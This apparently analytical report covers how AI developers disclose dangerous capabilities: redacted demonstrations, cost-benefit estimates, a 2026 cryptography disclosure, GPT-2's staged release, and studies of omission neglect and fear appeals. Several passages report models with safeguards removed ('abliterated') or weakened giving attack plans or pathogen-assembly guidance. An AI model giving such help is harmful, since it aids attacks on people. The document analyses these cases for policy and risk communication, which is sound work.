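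A redacted recording is more vivid than a table, but it shows less about how often the model succeeds. Redaction can also fail if someone recognises a blurred program from its layout or from an error message the editor missed. Before release, the developer could give the recording to a security specialist who doesn't know what the flaw is and ask them to identify it.

Private recipients rarely need the full method. When a model finds a flaw in a program, the program's maker needs details of the flaw but not the prompts that led the model to it. Government testers may need the prompts and tools to reproduce the result, and companies that monitor networks need to know what an intrusion looks like. Lawmakers in a closed briefing can understand the risk without any of these details.

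Each additional recipient makes a leak more likely. If each has an independent 2 per cent chance of leaking the method, the chance of at least one leak is about 10 per cent with 5 recipients and 33 per cent with 20. The developer can reduce the damage by dividing the material so that no single leak reveals all of it.

### Weighing benefit against harm

The developer of the example model could try to quantify the benefit and risk of publishing. Suppose publishing the full method has a 30 per cent chance of letting defenders prevent 10 units of harm, and a 5 per cent chance of enabling an attack that does 100 units of harm. The units are arbitrary and could stand for millions of dollars.

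| | Expected benefit | Expected harm | Benefit minus harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the fix | 0.3 × 10 = 3 | 0.05 × 100 = 5 | −2 |
| After the fix | 0.2 × 10 = 2 | 0.05 × 20 = 1 | +1 |

The developer withholds the method at first because the expected harm is larger than the benefit. Once the patch is out, an attack can reach only the companies that haven't installed it, so its harm falls from 100 units to 20. The benefit also falls, since the patch leaves defenders less to do, but they can still use the details to check for earlier intrusions and to look for similar flaws in their own programs. The benefit is now larger than the harm, so the developer publishes the method.

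Every input here is a guess, and the decision before the fix depends heavily on the chance of an attack. The break-even point is 3 per cent. If the chance were 2 per cent instead of the developer's estimate of 5, the expected harm before the fix would be 2 units and the developer should publish at once. Few experts could say with confidence which figure is right. After the fix, the break-even point is 10 per cent, twice the developer's estimate. Waiting for the patch therefore changes the decision to publishing and makes it less likely to be wrong because of an error in the estimate.

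The 5 per cent should also include only attacks that publication would cause. If attackers had a 3 per cent chance of finding the flaw without help, and publishing the method raised this to 5 per cent, only the increase of 2 percentage points would count, and the expected harm would again be 2 units. The same correction applies to the benefit if the maker was likely to find the flaw anyway.

The table also leaves out intermediate levels of disclosure. Before the fix, publishing only the success rates and conditions might have a 10 per cent chance of prompting defenders to prevent 10 units of harm, and a 0.2 per cent chance of helping an attacker cause 100. The expected net reduction in harm is 1 − 0.2 = 0.8 units, which is better than either silence or full publication.

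When the figures are close, the developer has a good reason to wait, because publication can't be undone. But while it waits, the companies remain exposed and attackers may find the flaw. The possible harm from a pandemic agent might be 100,000 units, so even a 1 in 20,000 chance of it adds 5 units of expected harm. Nobody can estimate a probability that small with much accuracy. In such cases the calculation is more useful for identifying which guess matters most than for producing an answer.

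A dangerous secret is more likely to be published by mistake when more developers know it. Suppose that publication would be harmful, and that each developer who knows the secret has a 20 per cent chance of wrongly judging it safe to publish. With one developer, the chance of publication is 20 per cent. With two who decide independently it is 36 per cent, and with five it is 67 per cent, because only one of them has to misjudge the risk for the secret to be published. Bostrom and two colleagues named this the unilateralist's curse. Developers can avoid it by agreeing on what to publish before any of them publishes.

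### The cryptography announcement of December 2026

Anthropic and OpenAI coordinated their statement of 5 December 2026 about the weaknesses that each had found in widely used cryptography. They said the weaknesses were in the underlying mathematics and had always been there. This makes them much harder to repair than an ordinary software flaw, because everyone who uses an affected algorithm has to replace it.

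The companies told the US government first and consulted it on "what to disclose and when", so the public heard of the discoveries from the government three days before the companies confirmed that they were the source. The statement declared the post-quantum standards sound. These standards rely on different mathematics, and both companies had moved up their own switch to them from several years away to the first half of 2027. The findings were unrelated to Anthropic's lattice research, though many people had confused the two. The companies withheld the algorithms' names, the methods and the exact dates of discovery.

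This was a form of coordinated disclosure, but it differed from the usual software case, in which the maker can prepare a patch in secret and announce the flaw afterwards. The replacement standards already existed, and the slow part was getting banks, governments and companies around the world to adopt them, which nobody can organise in secret. As with the master-key locks, the developers had to draw attention to the weakness to get it fixed.

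On 2 December the NSA and two other US agencies said that companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptography in use, but that recent advances did not present "an immediate and widespread threat". In a separate notice the same day, the NSA called the discoveries "a significant threat" to systems protecting sensitive information, according to The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026). Reuters could not immediately reconcile the two statements.

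Both can be true, because spies already collect encrypted messages in the hope of reading them later. A weakness that few people can exploit today may still endanger information that must stay secret for twenty years. Neither notice explained this well to a general reader.

Britain's National Cyber Security Centre was clearer about the consequences, even though it disclosed no more about the weakness. Ollie Whitehouse, the centre's chief technology officer, told journalists on 3 December that the discovery was new and valid, and that it concerned algorithms in current use (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*). The centre had learned of it from its US partner through classified channels. Whitehouse wouldn't name the algorithms or say whether an attack would need a quantum computer. He saw no immediate threat, didn't expect criminals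 to be able to exploit the discovery, and said that the public generally "should not worry about their bank account security". The centre kept its 2030 deadline for moving the most important systems, but he warned organisations that it was not optional.

#### What withholding achieved

The names of the algorithms did not stay entirely secret. Within hours of the NSA's notice, *What to Make of the NSA Advisory* (Valsorda, 2026) compared its guidance with the agency's earlier recommendations and concluded that 256-bit elliptic curves, which protect much of the internet's traffic, were probably broken or much weaker than people had thought. *Cryptography rumors are getting more specific* (Cook, 2026) observed that vague rumours had become specific by 5 December.

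The inference could be wrong. Matishak and Martin point out that the guidance told operators to remove several algorithms without saying that any of them was broken, and that none of these had been approved for the most sensitive US systems. The experts also disagreed in public remarks collected by Soghoian, a privacy and security researcher, in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (2026). The head of Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company that had received a briefing, advised people to assume that both elliptic curves and RSA, another common type of encryption, were affected. A former NSA official said that people were reading too much into the notices. As Soghoian understood it, the people who knew the answer had promised to keep it secret.

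Soghoian worries that an uninformed public will push organisations into changing their systems too quickly. A rushed replacement costs more than a planned one and can take important services offline. *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion* (Geller, 2026) reported that experts saw no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption, though they wanted businesses to adopt the new algorithms quickly. The important evidence was private, so outside experts could judge only what was public.

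The case for withholding the method seems much stronger than the case for withholding the names. An attacker would gain enormously from the method, while most defenders don't need it. Defenders could use the names to decide which systems to replace first, and what to rely on until then if they can't switch for several years. Valsorda thought that RSA and a larger elliptic curve might serve as a stopgap, but he had to guess. After his post, any capable attacker already knew where to look. Attackers would still have learned something from an official confirmation, because it would have removed their doubt and the weaknesses may extend further than outsiders supposed. The companies and the government may have had good reasons like these, but they didn't give them publicly.

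Most of the market reaction came before the companies spoke. The Korea Times' *Bitcoin tumbles nearly 14% as encryption alert dents sentiment* (2026) reports that bitcoin fell by almost 14 per cent on 3 December, to below $53,000, before recovering some of the loss. Investors were also watching interest rates that day, so the warning may not explain the whole fall. Shares in cybersecurity companies rose sharply over the same week. On 5 December, according to The Rupture Brief, bitcoin rose 3 per cent, from about $43,300 to nearly $44,700, but lost the gain by mid-afternoon.

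The companies' reassurance gave long-term Bitcoin holders little useful information. It did not make clear whether the weaknesses affected the elliptic-curve signatures that owners use to authorise payments.

### Careful disclosure without slower research

If a discovery is too dangerous to publish, perhaps developers shouldn't look for it. OpenAI seems to have considered this. The blog post *Yes, P-256 is probably cooked* (int08h, 2026) quotes a report by The Information that OpenAI's chief research officer had told staff to stop using the company's AI on problems that might break cryptography, because he feared a breakthrough could "melt the internet".

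*In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (Goldwasser, 2026) argues against slowing research. Shafi Goldwasser is an MIT professor who won the Turing Award, computer science's highest honour, for work on the foundations of cryptography. She does support caution about disclosure, particularly when defenders need time to assess a discovery and prepare for it, and she welcomes closer coordination between AI developers, security agencies and cryptographers. But people trust an encryption method because many experts have tried and failed to break it, and nobody can assume that a mathematical discovery will stay within one country or a handful of companies.

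Her argument is strongest if hostile researchers would eventually find the same weaknesses. If they would do so in 2030, and a friendly laboratory finds them in 2026 and warns people, defenders have four years to replace their systems. If the warning helps the hostile researchers succeed in 2028, defenders still have two years, compared with none if the laboratory had not done the research. The argument is weaker if hostile researchers would never have found the weaknesses, or if a thief could steal the method from the laboratory before defenders were ready. A pause could also help if the laboratory used it to improve its security.

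Goldwasser co-founded Duality Technologies, which sells encryption products, and the AI companies that cite her article have their own reasons to want to continue the research, but neither fact refutes her argument. The pace of AI mathematics in 2026 makes it fairly plausible that others will catch up. That is a reason to continue the research under tight security, and also to tell defenders early, because secrecy protects people only briefly if others will soon make the same discovery.

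### GPT-2 and staged release

OpenAI had tried a different kind of partial disclosure in February 2019 with GPT-2, a language model that could write passable paragraphs. The company feared that people would use it to mass-produce fake news, reviews and comments, so it described the research publicly and released a small version, but held back the weights of the larger ones. It called this "an experiment in responsible disclosure", borrowing the term from computer security. It then released progressively larger versions, ending with the full model in November.

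Critics also drew on practices from computer security. Two master's students at Brown University built and published their own version of GPT-2 to show that a malicious actor could easily do the same. One of them told Shevlane and Dafoe that software flaws often stay private for only about a month, so a delay of several months was too long. Researchers at the University of Washington built Grover, a model designed to generate fake news, and published the code in the hope of improving defences.

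The comparison with software has a weakness, because nobody was preparing a patch. Developers can repair a program in a month, but the public won't learn to recognise machine-written text that quickly. The students' replication was good evidence that withholding the weights could delay misuse only briefly. When OpenAI released the full model, it said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. That might mean the staged release had worked, or that GPT-2 had never been very dangerous.

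Staged release has changed considerably since GPT-2, when each stage permanently gave everyone a larger model. In September 2026, Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) reported that OpenAI would soon release Astra broadly but initially limit its most powerful cybersecurity capabilities to trusted testers. Because the model runs on OpenAI's own computers, the company can withdraw a tester's access if something goes wrong. No one can withdraw access to downloaded weights, such as GPT-2's, or to a published mathematical method.

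## Whether softened demonstrations make people underestimate the threat

No published study has shown full AI demonstrations and softened ones, in which the developer withholds part of its evidence, to similar groups and compared what people came to believe. The available evidence comes from experiments on withheld information in economics and consumer psychology, and from a few demonstrations that journalists covered. It suggests that people often underestimate a threat when the part they see looks safer than the whole. But softening doesn't always make the visible part look safer, and in biology it may sometimes give the audience a more accurate view of the danger.

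### How each kind of softening misleads

The developer of the example model could soften its demonstration in five ways, and each invites a different mistake.

| Softening | What the developer shows | What the audience may wrongly conclude |
|---|---|---|
| Redaction | One recorded break-in, with the program's name and the commands hidden | The developer staged it, or is hiding something far worse |
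| Harmless stand-in task | The model solving a hacking puzzle written for students | The model is only good at puzzles |
| Weaker model | An older model that broke in on 1 of 10 undefended runs | The newest model does about as well |
| Active safeguards | The newest model failing in all 20 runs | The model is unable to break in |
| Mild wording | "Some ability to compromise test systems" | Almost anything, depending on the reader |

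Using a weaker model and leaving the safeguards on seem most likely to cause an underestimate, because they change the result itself. The expected harm was $60 million a year with the newest model's undefended success rate of 0.6. Someone who uses the older model's rate of 0.1 instead will get $10 million, and has no reason to doubt that figure because the older model's result is true. The 20 failures with safeguards on could lead to an even lower estimate.

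Hiding the commands removes almost nothing people need to judge the size of the risk if they are still told the success rate, such as 6 of 10 runs. Redaction does more damage when it also removes the number of runs or the conditions. It can even raise perceived risk if people imagine that the hidden part is worse than it is.

A stand-in task can make people overestimate or underestimate the threat. Solving a student hacking puzzle is much easier than breaking into a company network, so a perfect score could make people think the model is more capable than it is, but they could also dismiss the threat because the puzzle is so easy. To judge the model's abilities, they would need to know how often models that solve the puzzle can also break into a network, and usually only the developer knows that.

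Mild wording doesn't necessarily make people underestimate a threat. Readers of the climate reports thought even "very unlikely" meant a higher probability than the scientists intended. "Some ability" could describe success in 1 run out of 10 or in 6 out of 10, and the expected harm is six times greater in the second case.

### Why silence should count as bad news

According to one economic theory, softening a demonstration shouldn't fool anyone. Sanford Grossman, Paul Milgrom and other economists developed the theory around 1980 to explain why sellers might volunteer what they know about their goods.

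Suppose five developers have tested their models on the same network, and the models broke in on 0, 10, 30, 60 and 90 per cent of runs. Each developer wants to look safe, and the public knows that each has a result. If all five stay silent, the public's best guess about any of them is the average, 38 per cent. This makes the developer with 0 per cent look more dangerous than its result shows, so it publishes. The average of the remaining four is 47.5 per cent, so the developer with 10 per cent publishes as well. The developers with 30 and 60 per cent then publish for the same reason, and the public can infer that the one still silent had the worst result.

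People can take a developer's silence as a sign of a bad result only if they know about the tests, the developer could publish the truth without any downside, and it would have an obvious motive for hiding a bad result. AI demonstrations rarely meet all of these conditions. A developer may have an honest reason for hiding a method, such as keeping it from attackers. Some presenters also prefer results that look dangerous to results that look safe, so when a campaigner doesn't report the success rate, the missing runs are more likely to be failures.

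A sensible audience should therefore make a smaller correction. Say that half of all tested models are highly dangerous, and that developers withhold the success rate for 80 per cent of those and for 40 per cent of the rest. The chance that a model with a withheld rate is highly dangerous is then

(0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.4) = 67 per cent

An audience that ignores the omission will keep its estimate at 50 per cent. Withholding a success rate deserves more suspicion than withholding a method, because publishing the rate seldom helps an attacker.

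### What people do with missing information

Jin, Luca and Martin (2021) tested the theory with a simple game in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*. One player chose whether to reveal private information, and the other then had to act. The informed players tended to reveal only what was favourable to them. The other players should have treated silence as a sign of bad news, but without repeated feedback many of them were not sceptical enough. The informed players' expectations of how the others would act were accurate on average and strongly related to how much they withheld. They seem to have withheld information because they correctly expected the others to be too trusting of silence.

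In that game, people reacted too little to silence even though the motive for it was plain. The audience for an AI demonstration has a harder job because the presenter may have an innocent reason for leaving something out, and lawmakers rarely learn the real success rate after a briefing. Unlike the players, though, they may hear from a journalist or a rival expert about what the presenter omitted.

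Enke (2020), in *What You See Is All There Is*, measured the mistake more exactly. At the University of Bonn, participants estimated the average of six numbers drawn at random from 50, 70, 90, 110, 130 and 150. Each saw one number and guessed whether the average was above or below 100. A computer then showed them every other number on the same side of 100 as their guess. If there were fewer than three, it added numbers from the other side to make three. Participants had passed a quiz on this rule, so someone who had guessed "above" could work out that any hidden number was below 100, and so 70 on average.

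In one round, participants typically saw 150, 110, 150 and 110, with two numbers hidden. Counting each hidden number as 70 gives an average of 110, while averaging only the visible numbers gives 130. The median answer among the 74 participants was 120. In a control group of 40 people, the computer displayed a 70 or a 130 in place of each hidden number, and the median answer was 110, which was correct.

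Across all eight rounds, the average answer was about halfway between the correct one and the naive one. Enke describes a person's belief as

belief = (1 − χ) × correct answer + χ × naive answer

where χ is the degree of neglect, from 0 for none to 1 for complete. Suppose the developer of the example model shows viewers the 4 failures from its 10 undefended runs and hides the 6 successes, and that viewers know this is how it chose. The correct estimate of the success rate is 60 per cent and the naive one is 0. If χ is 0.5, viewers will estimate 30 per cent on average. Few of them may actually believe 30 per cent, though. Among participants who answered in a consistent way, Enke found that 87 per cent either corrected fully for the hidden numbers or ignored them completely. A room of lawmakers with an average estimate of 30 per cent might be half people who say 60 and half people who say 0.

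Enke paid participants for accuracy and told them exactly how the computer chose what to hide, whereas AI audiences seldom know how many runs there were or how the presenter chose among them. These audiences may therefore make less than half the needed correction, although guessing averages in a laboratory is very different from judging a cyberattack. Participants also neglected the hidden information more when the arithmetic was harder, so neglect may be worse for technical subjects. Six practice rounds with feedback didn't reduce this neglect. That result seems inconsistent with the importance of repeated feedback in the game that Jin and colleagues studied, unless people need many more rounds.

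Consumer psychologists have found that people also give too much weight to whatever a presenter mentions. In *Overestimating the Importance of the Given Information in Multiattribute Consumer Judgment*, Sanbonmatsu, Kardes and colleagues (2003) had 171 students read four comments about a bicycle and then list the features that matter most in any bicycle. On average, students listed 2.25 of the four features they had read about and 1.23 of four others that only other students had read about. The bias appeared whether the comments were positive or negative. Students who knew a lot about bicycles showed no clear bias, but there were only 18 of them.

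The same paper recounts an older experiment in which people estimated how often various faults stop a car from starting. When researchers cut the list from six faults to three, people should have moved the missing probability to "all other problems", but they mostly gave it to the three faults still on the list. An audience that watches the example model get in through a remote-login program may similarly forget that it could have other ways in.

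These findings predict that people will judge the danger by what they are shown, not that every softened demonstration will make them underestimate it. They will probably underestimate the danger if the developer shows refusals, and overestimate it if a campaigner shows fluent answers about viruses but omits the laboratory work.

#### The nearest AI experiments

*If trying to communicate about AI risks, make it vivid*, a forum post about an honours project led by Tabi Ward, describes an experiment with 1,794 people in the US, Britain and Australia. Each read a short story about an AI risk, such as deepfakes or the design of chemical weapons. Some stories followed a single victim and others gave statistics about the scale of the problem. All the stories raised concern, but those about victims raised it more, apparently because they were more vivid.

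If softening makes a demonstration less vivid, it will probably make it less worrying. But the experiment measured how concerned readers were, not how accurate their beliefs were, so it can't show whether the less worried readers were worse informed. The most compelling story, about a victim of a nerve agent designed by AI, was the only one set in a hypothetical future. The rest came from news reports. People's concern evidently doesn't depend much on whether the event has happened.

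Other researchers have varied the topic or the language. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, tested messages on 1,063 people, comparing warnings about extinction with warnings about nearer harms, such as lost jobs. *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026) describes an experiment that surveyed people before and after they read a briefing on AI risks, written either in language that makes AI sound human or in language that doesn't. The same design could test softened demonstrations, with a redacted and an unredacted recording in place of the two briefings.

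### Demonstrations in Washington and in the press

CivAI comes closest to allowing a comparison, because it has made both a softened demonstration and a much fuller one. In the softened version, on its public page, a visitor might watch a model give advice on hiding an affair. This reveals little about whether the model would help with a virus, since a developer can train it to be permissive about adultery but strict about pathogens. The visitor could leave thinking the problem is only that models give improper advice.

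CivAI tries to keep people from underestimating the threat by describing real attacks beside the demonstration, including a January 2025 bombing in Las Vegas by a man who had used AI in his planning. Nobody seems to have surveyed visitors about what they concluded. Many visitors probably underestimate the threat before they see the demonstration, and a softened version may fail to correct them. Lucas Hansen, CivAI's co-founder, told News From The States that most Americans hardly notice the link between AI and biological threats.

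The private version, which shocked congressional staff, removed much less. According to TIME, the app would explain any step at the click of a button. CivAI still softened this version by using older models, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Google and Anthropic had since strengthened the safeguards on their newer, more powerful models. A viewer could therefore overestimate how readily the newest models would comply and underestimate how capable they are.

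The strong reaction in Washington doesn't show that the fuller version works better. The two versions differed in subject, models and setting, and congressional staff who deal with national security are not typical website visitors.

An earlier demonstration for officials used a physical prop. In 2023 Kevin Esvelt, a genetic engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, asked ChatGPT how to assemble a pathogen that could cause mass death. According to The New York Times, the instructions were accurate. Esvelt put the unassembled biological pieces into test tubes, and a colleague took them to a White House meeting. *How to solve AI biosecurity* identifies the colleague as Rocco Casagrande, a biochemist and former United Nations weapons inspector. The tubes were harmless because nobody had assembled the pieces, which is also the step where a novice would be most likely to fail. Officials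 who saw them could easily have thought the hard part was over, so the harmless version may have exaggerated the threat.

#### The House briefing

At NCITE's closed House briefing in April 2026, lawmakers tried unguarded models. The organisers also showed them how an ordinary model and an abliterated one had responded when asked to plan an attack on a public celebration in Washington. The ordinary model refused and the abliterated one gave step-by-step instructions, so lawmakers could see what the refusal mechanism prevents.

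The published accounts don't mention any check on whether the answers were correct. Nickel reported that the committee's chairman, Andrew Garbarino, asked how to kidnap a member of Congress and got an answer in under three seconds. Representative Gabe Evans said the models "gave answers to all of those things", including how to make a nuclear bomb. An answer about a kidnapping or a shooting is more worrying than one about a nuclear bomb, because a kidnapper or shooter needs much less besides a plan.

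Because the organisers concealed the models' names, lawmakers also couldn't tell whether they had seen leading models or small, outdated ones. They learned the important fact that unguarded models exist and will answer, but they had little basis for estimating how much the answers would help an attacker compared with an ordinary web search.

#### The New York Times transcripts

The New York Times withheld the details that could help an attacker, and Esvelt considered some of his chats too dangerous to share even with the paper. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI replied that the chats did not contain enough detail for someone to cause harm. Google said its biologists had found that the information in its model's chats was publicly available and harmless, and that its newest models would refuse the more serious requests. Alexandra Sanderford of Anthropic distinguished between "plausible-sounding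 text" and what a person would need to act.

Readers couldn't judge between the scientists and the companies, because the redaction had removed the details in dispute. The paper partly made up for this by showing the transcripts to seven outside experts. Moritz Hanke of Johns Hopkins called some of the proposed strategies "remarkably creative and realistic". Jens Kuhn, a bioweapons expert, thought the logistical advice could help skilled biologists refine a plan. Gustavo Palacios, a virologist at Mount Sinai, doubted that an amateur could assemble a virus, which he compared to a fine Swiss watch, but he worried about experienced people using AI.

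The experts' remarks are more consistent than the argument with the companies suggests. The chats probably wouldn't have enabled a novice to make a virus, but they might have helped a trained person. Readers could miss the possible help to trained people if they took in only the companies' reply. Those who remembered only the chatbots' chilling advice could overlook the experts' doubts about novices, or the paper's statement that most experts still consider a major catastrophe unlikely.

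What readers concluded is unknown. Later news somewhat supported the concern about trained people. In September 2026, Anthropic said it had blocked scientists who used its models "in ways that could support biological weapons development", according to CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI*. That doesn't settle whether the April transcripts were usable.

### The "nothing bad happened" argument

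Some writers on AI safety forums argue that even a detailed demonstration will persuade few sceptics if it is run where it can't hurt anyone. A knowledgeable sceptic will notice that the testers told the model to attack a network, gave it the tools, and watched it do so. Since nothing harmful or surprising happened, the sceptic sees no reason to think differently. A demonstration that did real damage might be more convincing, but nobody should stage one.

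Whether this is right depends on what the sceptic doubts. Suppose she puts the odds at 10 to 1 that the example model's true success rate is 10 per cent rather than 60 per cent. The chance of exactly 6 successes in 10 runs is about 25 per cent if the true rate is 60 per cent and about 0.014 per cent if it is 10 per cent, so the result is roughly 1,800 times as likely under the higher rate. If she trusts the report, she should now put the odds at about 180 to 1 in favour of the higher rate, even though the test hurt nobody.

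If the developer shows her only a clip of one successful run, she learns far less. A model with a true success rate of 10 per cent has a 65 per cent chance of succeeding at least once in 10 runs, and a model with a rate of 60 per cent is almost certain to succeed at least once. The odds that the model has the higher rate therefore move only from 10 to 1 against to about 6.5 to 1 against, and she would be right to find the clip unimpressive. The developer could persuade her without any extra danger by telling her how many runs it made and how many succeeded.

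Someone may accept that the model can break in but expect companies and governments to handle it sensibly. Neither the clip nor the count would change their mind, because they already expected the result. They might change their mind if they learned how slowly companies install security updates, or how many people have already tried to misuse similar models.

A harmless demonstration can also persuade people if it reproduces the thing they doubt. Someone who can't believe that a small metal object could hurt a person from a distance may change their mind after seeing a gun destroy an apple across a field. For someone who doubts that AI can get into a well-secured network, a student puzzle is a poor substitute for a real network. A simulated network like Zero Energy is much better because it has no deliberate way in.

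### The case for softening

Softening has advantages. CivAI's private app could have helped a malicious visitor if it had been on the public page, whereas the advice about hiding an affair could not. A restrained presentation also gives people less reason to panic, although there is still little evidence of public panic about AI findings.

A frightening demonstration may also be unnecessary. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) describes a survey of the audience at a Harvard event with a talk and a conversation. The median estimate of the probability of existential risk, if advanced AI develops unimpeded, rose from 50 to 70 per cent. People who knew least about the subject tended to change their estimates the most. The audience had chosen to attend, and nobody knows whether 70 per cent is closer to the truth than 50, but plain talk clearly can change beliefs.

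The best argument for softening is that it can keep a demonstration from implying more than the evidence supports. On its public page, CivAI rates the help that present AI gives with dangerous activities as "slight", which fits the laboratory trial that found no significant effect on multistage work. Someone who has just watched a model write instructions for a pathogen will probably believe the help is more than slight. A visitor to the public page may therefore form an estimate closer to CivAI's than a staffer who saw the private app would.

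This argument works in biology because the most alarming evidence there, a fluent answer, is a poor measure of the danger. It works less well for trained biologists, since both Kuhn and Palacios thought AI could help people with experience. It doesn't work for the example model, whose developer has counted actual break-ins. Hiding its 6 successes in 10 runs would remove some of the best evidence anyone has.

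### Correcting for what the audience can't see

Developers can reduce the misunderstanding and keep most of the safety benefit of softening, most simply by saying what they left out. In a further experiment with 72 people, Enke added an on-screen reminder to think about the numbers participants couldn't see, and neglect of those numbers fell by about half. If the reminder worked equally well on viewers who saw only the example model's 4 failures, their average estimate would rise from 30 to 45 per cent, still short of 60.

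It may help to tell people what matters before they see a demonstration. Sanbonmatsu and colleagues had 98 students read three good things about a car. Some then rated the importance of those three features and of "all other" features, while the rest rated a full list of nine. On a scale from −4 to 4, the students with the short list gave the car an average of 1.65, and those with the full list gave it 0.31. In another experiment, with 83 students, describing a second car in more detail lowered the average rating of the first from 1.29 to 0.66. Before a briefing, a developer could hand out a list of what a good test report includes, such as the number of runs, the state of the safeguards and the presence of defenders. Lawmakers would then notice if the presenter skipped an item.

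Such reminders depend on somebody choosing to give them. *The influence of positive affect on sensitivity to important omissions* makes this point about cues in general, and a developer that benefits from an omission has little reason to point it out. A VoxEU column about the disclosure game recommends that policymakers help customers "to understand the sound of silence". Policymakers could do this by requiring developers to fill in a standard form and write "not disclosed" beside any result they withhold.

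A developer should also give the reason for an omission, so that people can distinguish security from embarrassment. But a vague statement such as "we have left out the most dangerous parts" could make them imagine something worse than the truth. Giving the unsoftened success rate alongside it leaves less to the imagination. The developer of the example model might introduce its redacted recording like this:

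> We have hidden the program's name and the commands because many companies have not yet installed the fix. With safeguards off and no defenders, the model succeeded in 6 of 10 runs, and the recording shows one of those successes. With defenders it succeeded in 1 of 10 runs, and with safeguards on it failed in all 20 runs.

Enke's control group never saw the hidden numbers either, but they were shown a 70 or a 130 in place of each one, and about 80 per cent of them followed the correct rule. This is encouraging because it suggests that people may not need to see the withheld material if they have an honest summary of it. A success rate is easy to summarise in this way, but it is much harder to put a number on whether a set of instructions would work in a laboratory.

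For the public to judge the threat from a softened demonstration, a trusted third party has to see everything and report a conclusion. The seven experts who read the transcripts for The New York Times did roughly this, and readers learned more from them than from the chatbots' words or the companies' denials. CivAI also consulted outside biologists, but TIME's account doesn't name them, so a reader can't judge their expertise or independence. The third party also needs a precise question, because an audience told that the steps are correct will tend to assume that a novice could carry them out, which may not be true.

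## How strongly to depict the threat

The developer of the example model could introduce its recording of a break-in by reading out the results in a calm voice, or it could add ominous music and a mocked-up front page about a ruined company. The model's success rate is the same in both versions, but the second is more frightening. A presenter who wants companies or lawmakers to act has to decide whether more fear will help.

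Psychologists have studied this question since the early 1950s, mostly with messages about health. A fear appeal is a message that depicts a threat to get people to take a recommended action, such as getting vaccinated. In a typical experiment, researchers randomly assign some people to a frightening message and others to a milder message, an unrelated one or none. They then compare the groups' attitudes to the recommended action, intentions or behaviour. The messages may differ by only a sentence or two. In a 1984 experiment on breast cancer, the milder text said that one woman in fourteen would develop the disease, and the stronger text added, "You also run that risk!"

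### Rival predictions about fear

The simplest view is the linear model, in which a more frightening message is always more persuasive. A developer who accepted it would choose the most alarming presentation that was still true.

The rival view, the curvilinear model, is that fear makes a message more persuasive up to a point, beyond which people stop listening, avoid the subject or dismiss the message as exaggerated. The idea draws heavily on an early experiment on dental hygiene by Irving Janis and Seymour Feshbach, in which the most frightening lecture changed pupils' habits the least. If the curvilinear model is right, presenters should expect some lawmakers to dismiss a shocking AI demonstration as hype.

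Later theories paid more attention to what frightened people think about. In protection motivation theory, which the psychologist Ronald Rogers proposed in 1975 and revised in 1983, a person makes two judgements:

1. In the threat appraisal, they ask how severe the harm would be and how likely it is to happen to them. Any reward for carrying on as before counts against acting.
2. In the coping appraisal, they ask whether the recommended action works and whether they are able to take it. The cost of the action counts against it.

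The two appraisals together determine how strongly the person intends to protect themselves. An IT manager who watches the example model break in might decide that a break-in would cost $3 million, that her company runs the vulnerable program, and that installing the update would take one evening. She would then have a strong motive to install it. Fear matters in this theory mainly because it makes the harm seem more severe.

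Kim Witte gave fear a larger role in the extended parallel process model of 1992, which *Fear Appeals*, a university textbook chapter, describes as the most frequently used theory of fear appeals today. It has a sequence of steps:

1. The person judges the threat. If it seems trivial or irrelevant, they ignore the message.
2. If it seems serious, they become afraid, and the fear makes them consider the recommended action.
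3. If they think the action works and that they can take it, they try to control the danger by acting.
4. If they don't, they try to control the fear instead. They may deny the threat, avoid thinking about it or get angry with the person who frightened them.

In Witte's model, people switch from controlling the danger to controlling their fear when the threat seems greater than their ability to deal with it, so there is no fixed level at which fear becomes excessive. The same recording could therefore prompt the IT manager to act but lead a pensioner, who can't update a network, to dismiss it as nonsense.

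Witte and Allen's *A meta-analysis of fear appeals* (2000) reported that strong messages persuaded people more than weak ones, but that fear appeals also produced avoidance and resentment.

### The average effect

The largest meta-analysis on this subject, *Appealing to Fear* (Tannenbaum, Hepler and colleagues, 2015), screened 430 reports and combined the results of 127 articles into one estimate. The articles covered 248 separate samples and 27,372 people. The meta-analysis included only experiments that varied how much fear the message depicted. When an experiment had several groups, it compared the most frightening message with the least frightening condition, which could be no message at all. It averaged each sample's results on attitudes, intentions and behaviour into a single score.

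The average effect was d = 0.29, with a 95 per cent interval of 0.22 to 0.35. The effect size d is the difference between two groups' averages, measured in standard deviations. If scores follow a bell curve, the chance that a random person shown the frightening message outscores a random person from the comparison group is

Φ(d / √2) = Φ(0.29 / 1.414) ≈ 58 per cent

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. A message with no effect would give 50 per cent.

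The effect on a yes-or-no decision depends on how many people would have acted anyway. If 10 in 100 would have installed an update without the frightening message, a d of 0.29 raises that to about 16. In *There is something to fear* (2015), a University of Illinois press release about the study, coauthor Dolores Albarracín called the effect small and warned against treating fear appeals as a panacea. But she also said that fear appeals more than double the probability of change, which is hard to reconcile with the published average.

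The effects also vary widely around the average. Tannenbaum and colleagues attribute 85 per cent of the variance between samples to real differences and the rest to chance. By a rough calculation from the interval around the average, individual results had a standard deviation of about 0.52, so the true effects had one of about 0.48. If the true effects follow a bell curve, about 27 per cent of them are below zero.

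This is compatible with the paper's conclusion that there are "no identified circumstances" in which fear appeals backfire. That conclusion is about categories, such as messages about smoking or messages for students, none of which had an average effect clearly below zero. Individual messages can still fail badly. In a 1966 experiment with 52 smokers, the more frightening message made them much less likely to have a chest X-ray (d = −1.57). A developer stages only one demonstration, which could do much worse than the average of 248 results.

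### Moderate and high fear

To choose between the linear and curvilinear models, researchers need at least three levels of fear in the same experiment, because what one team calls "low" another may call "moderate". Only 21 of the 248 samples that Tannenbaum and colleagues analyzed had at least three levels. When they compared the highest level with the middle one, the difference was d = −0.05, with an interval of −0.34 to 0.24.

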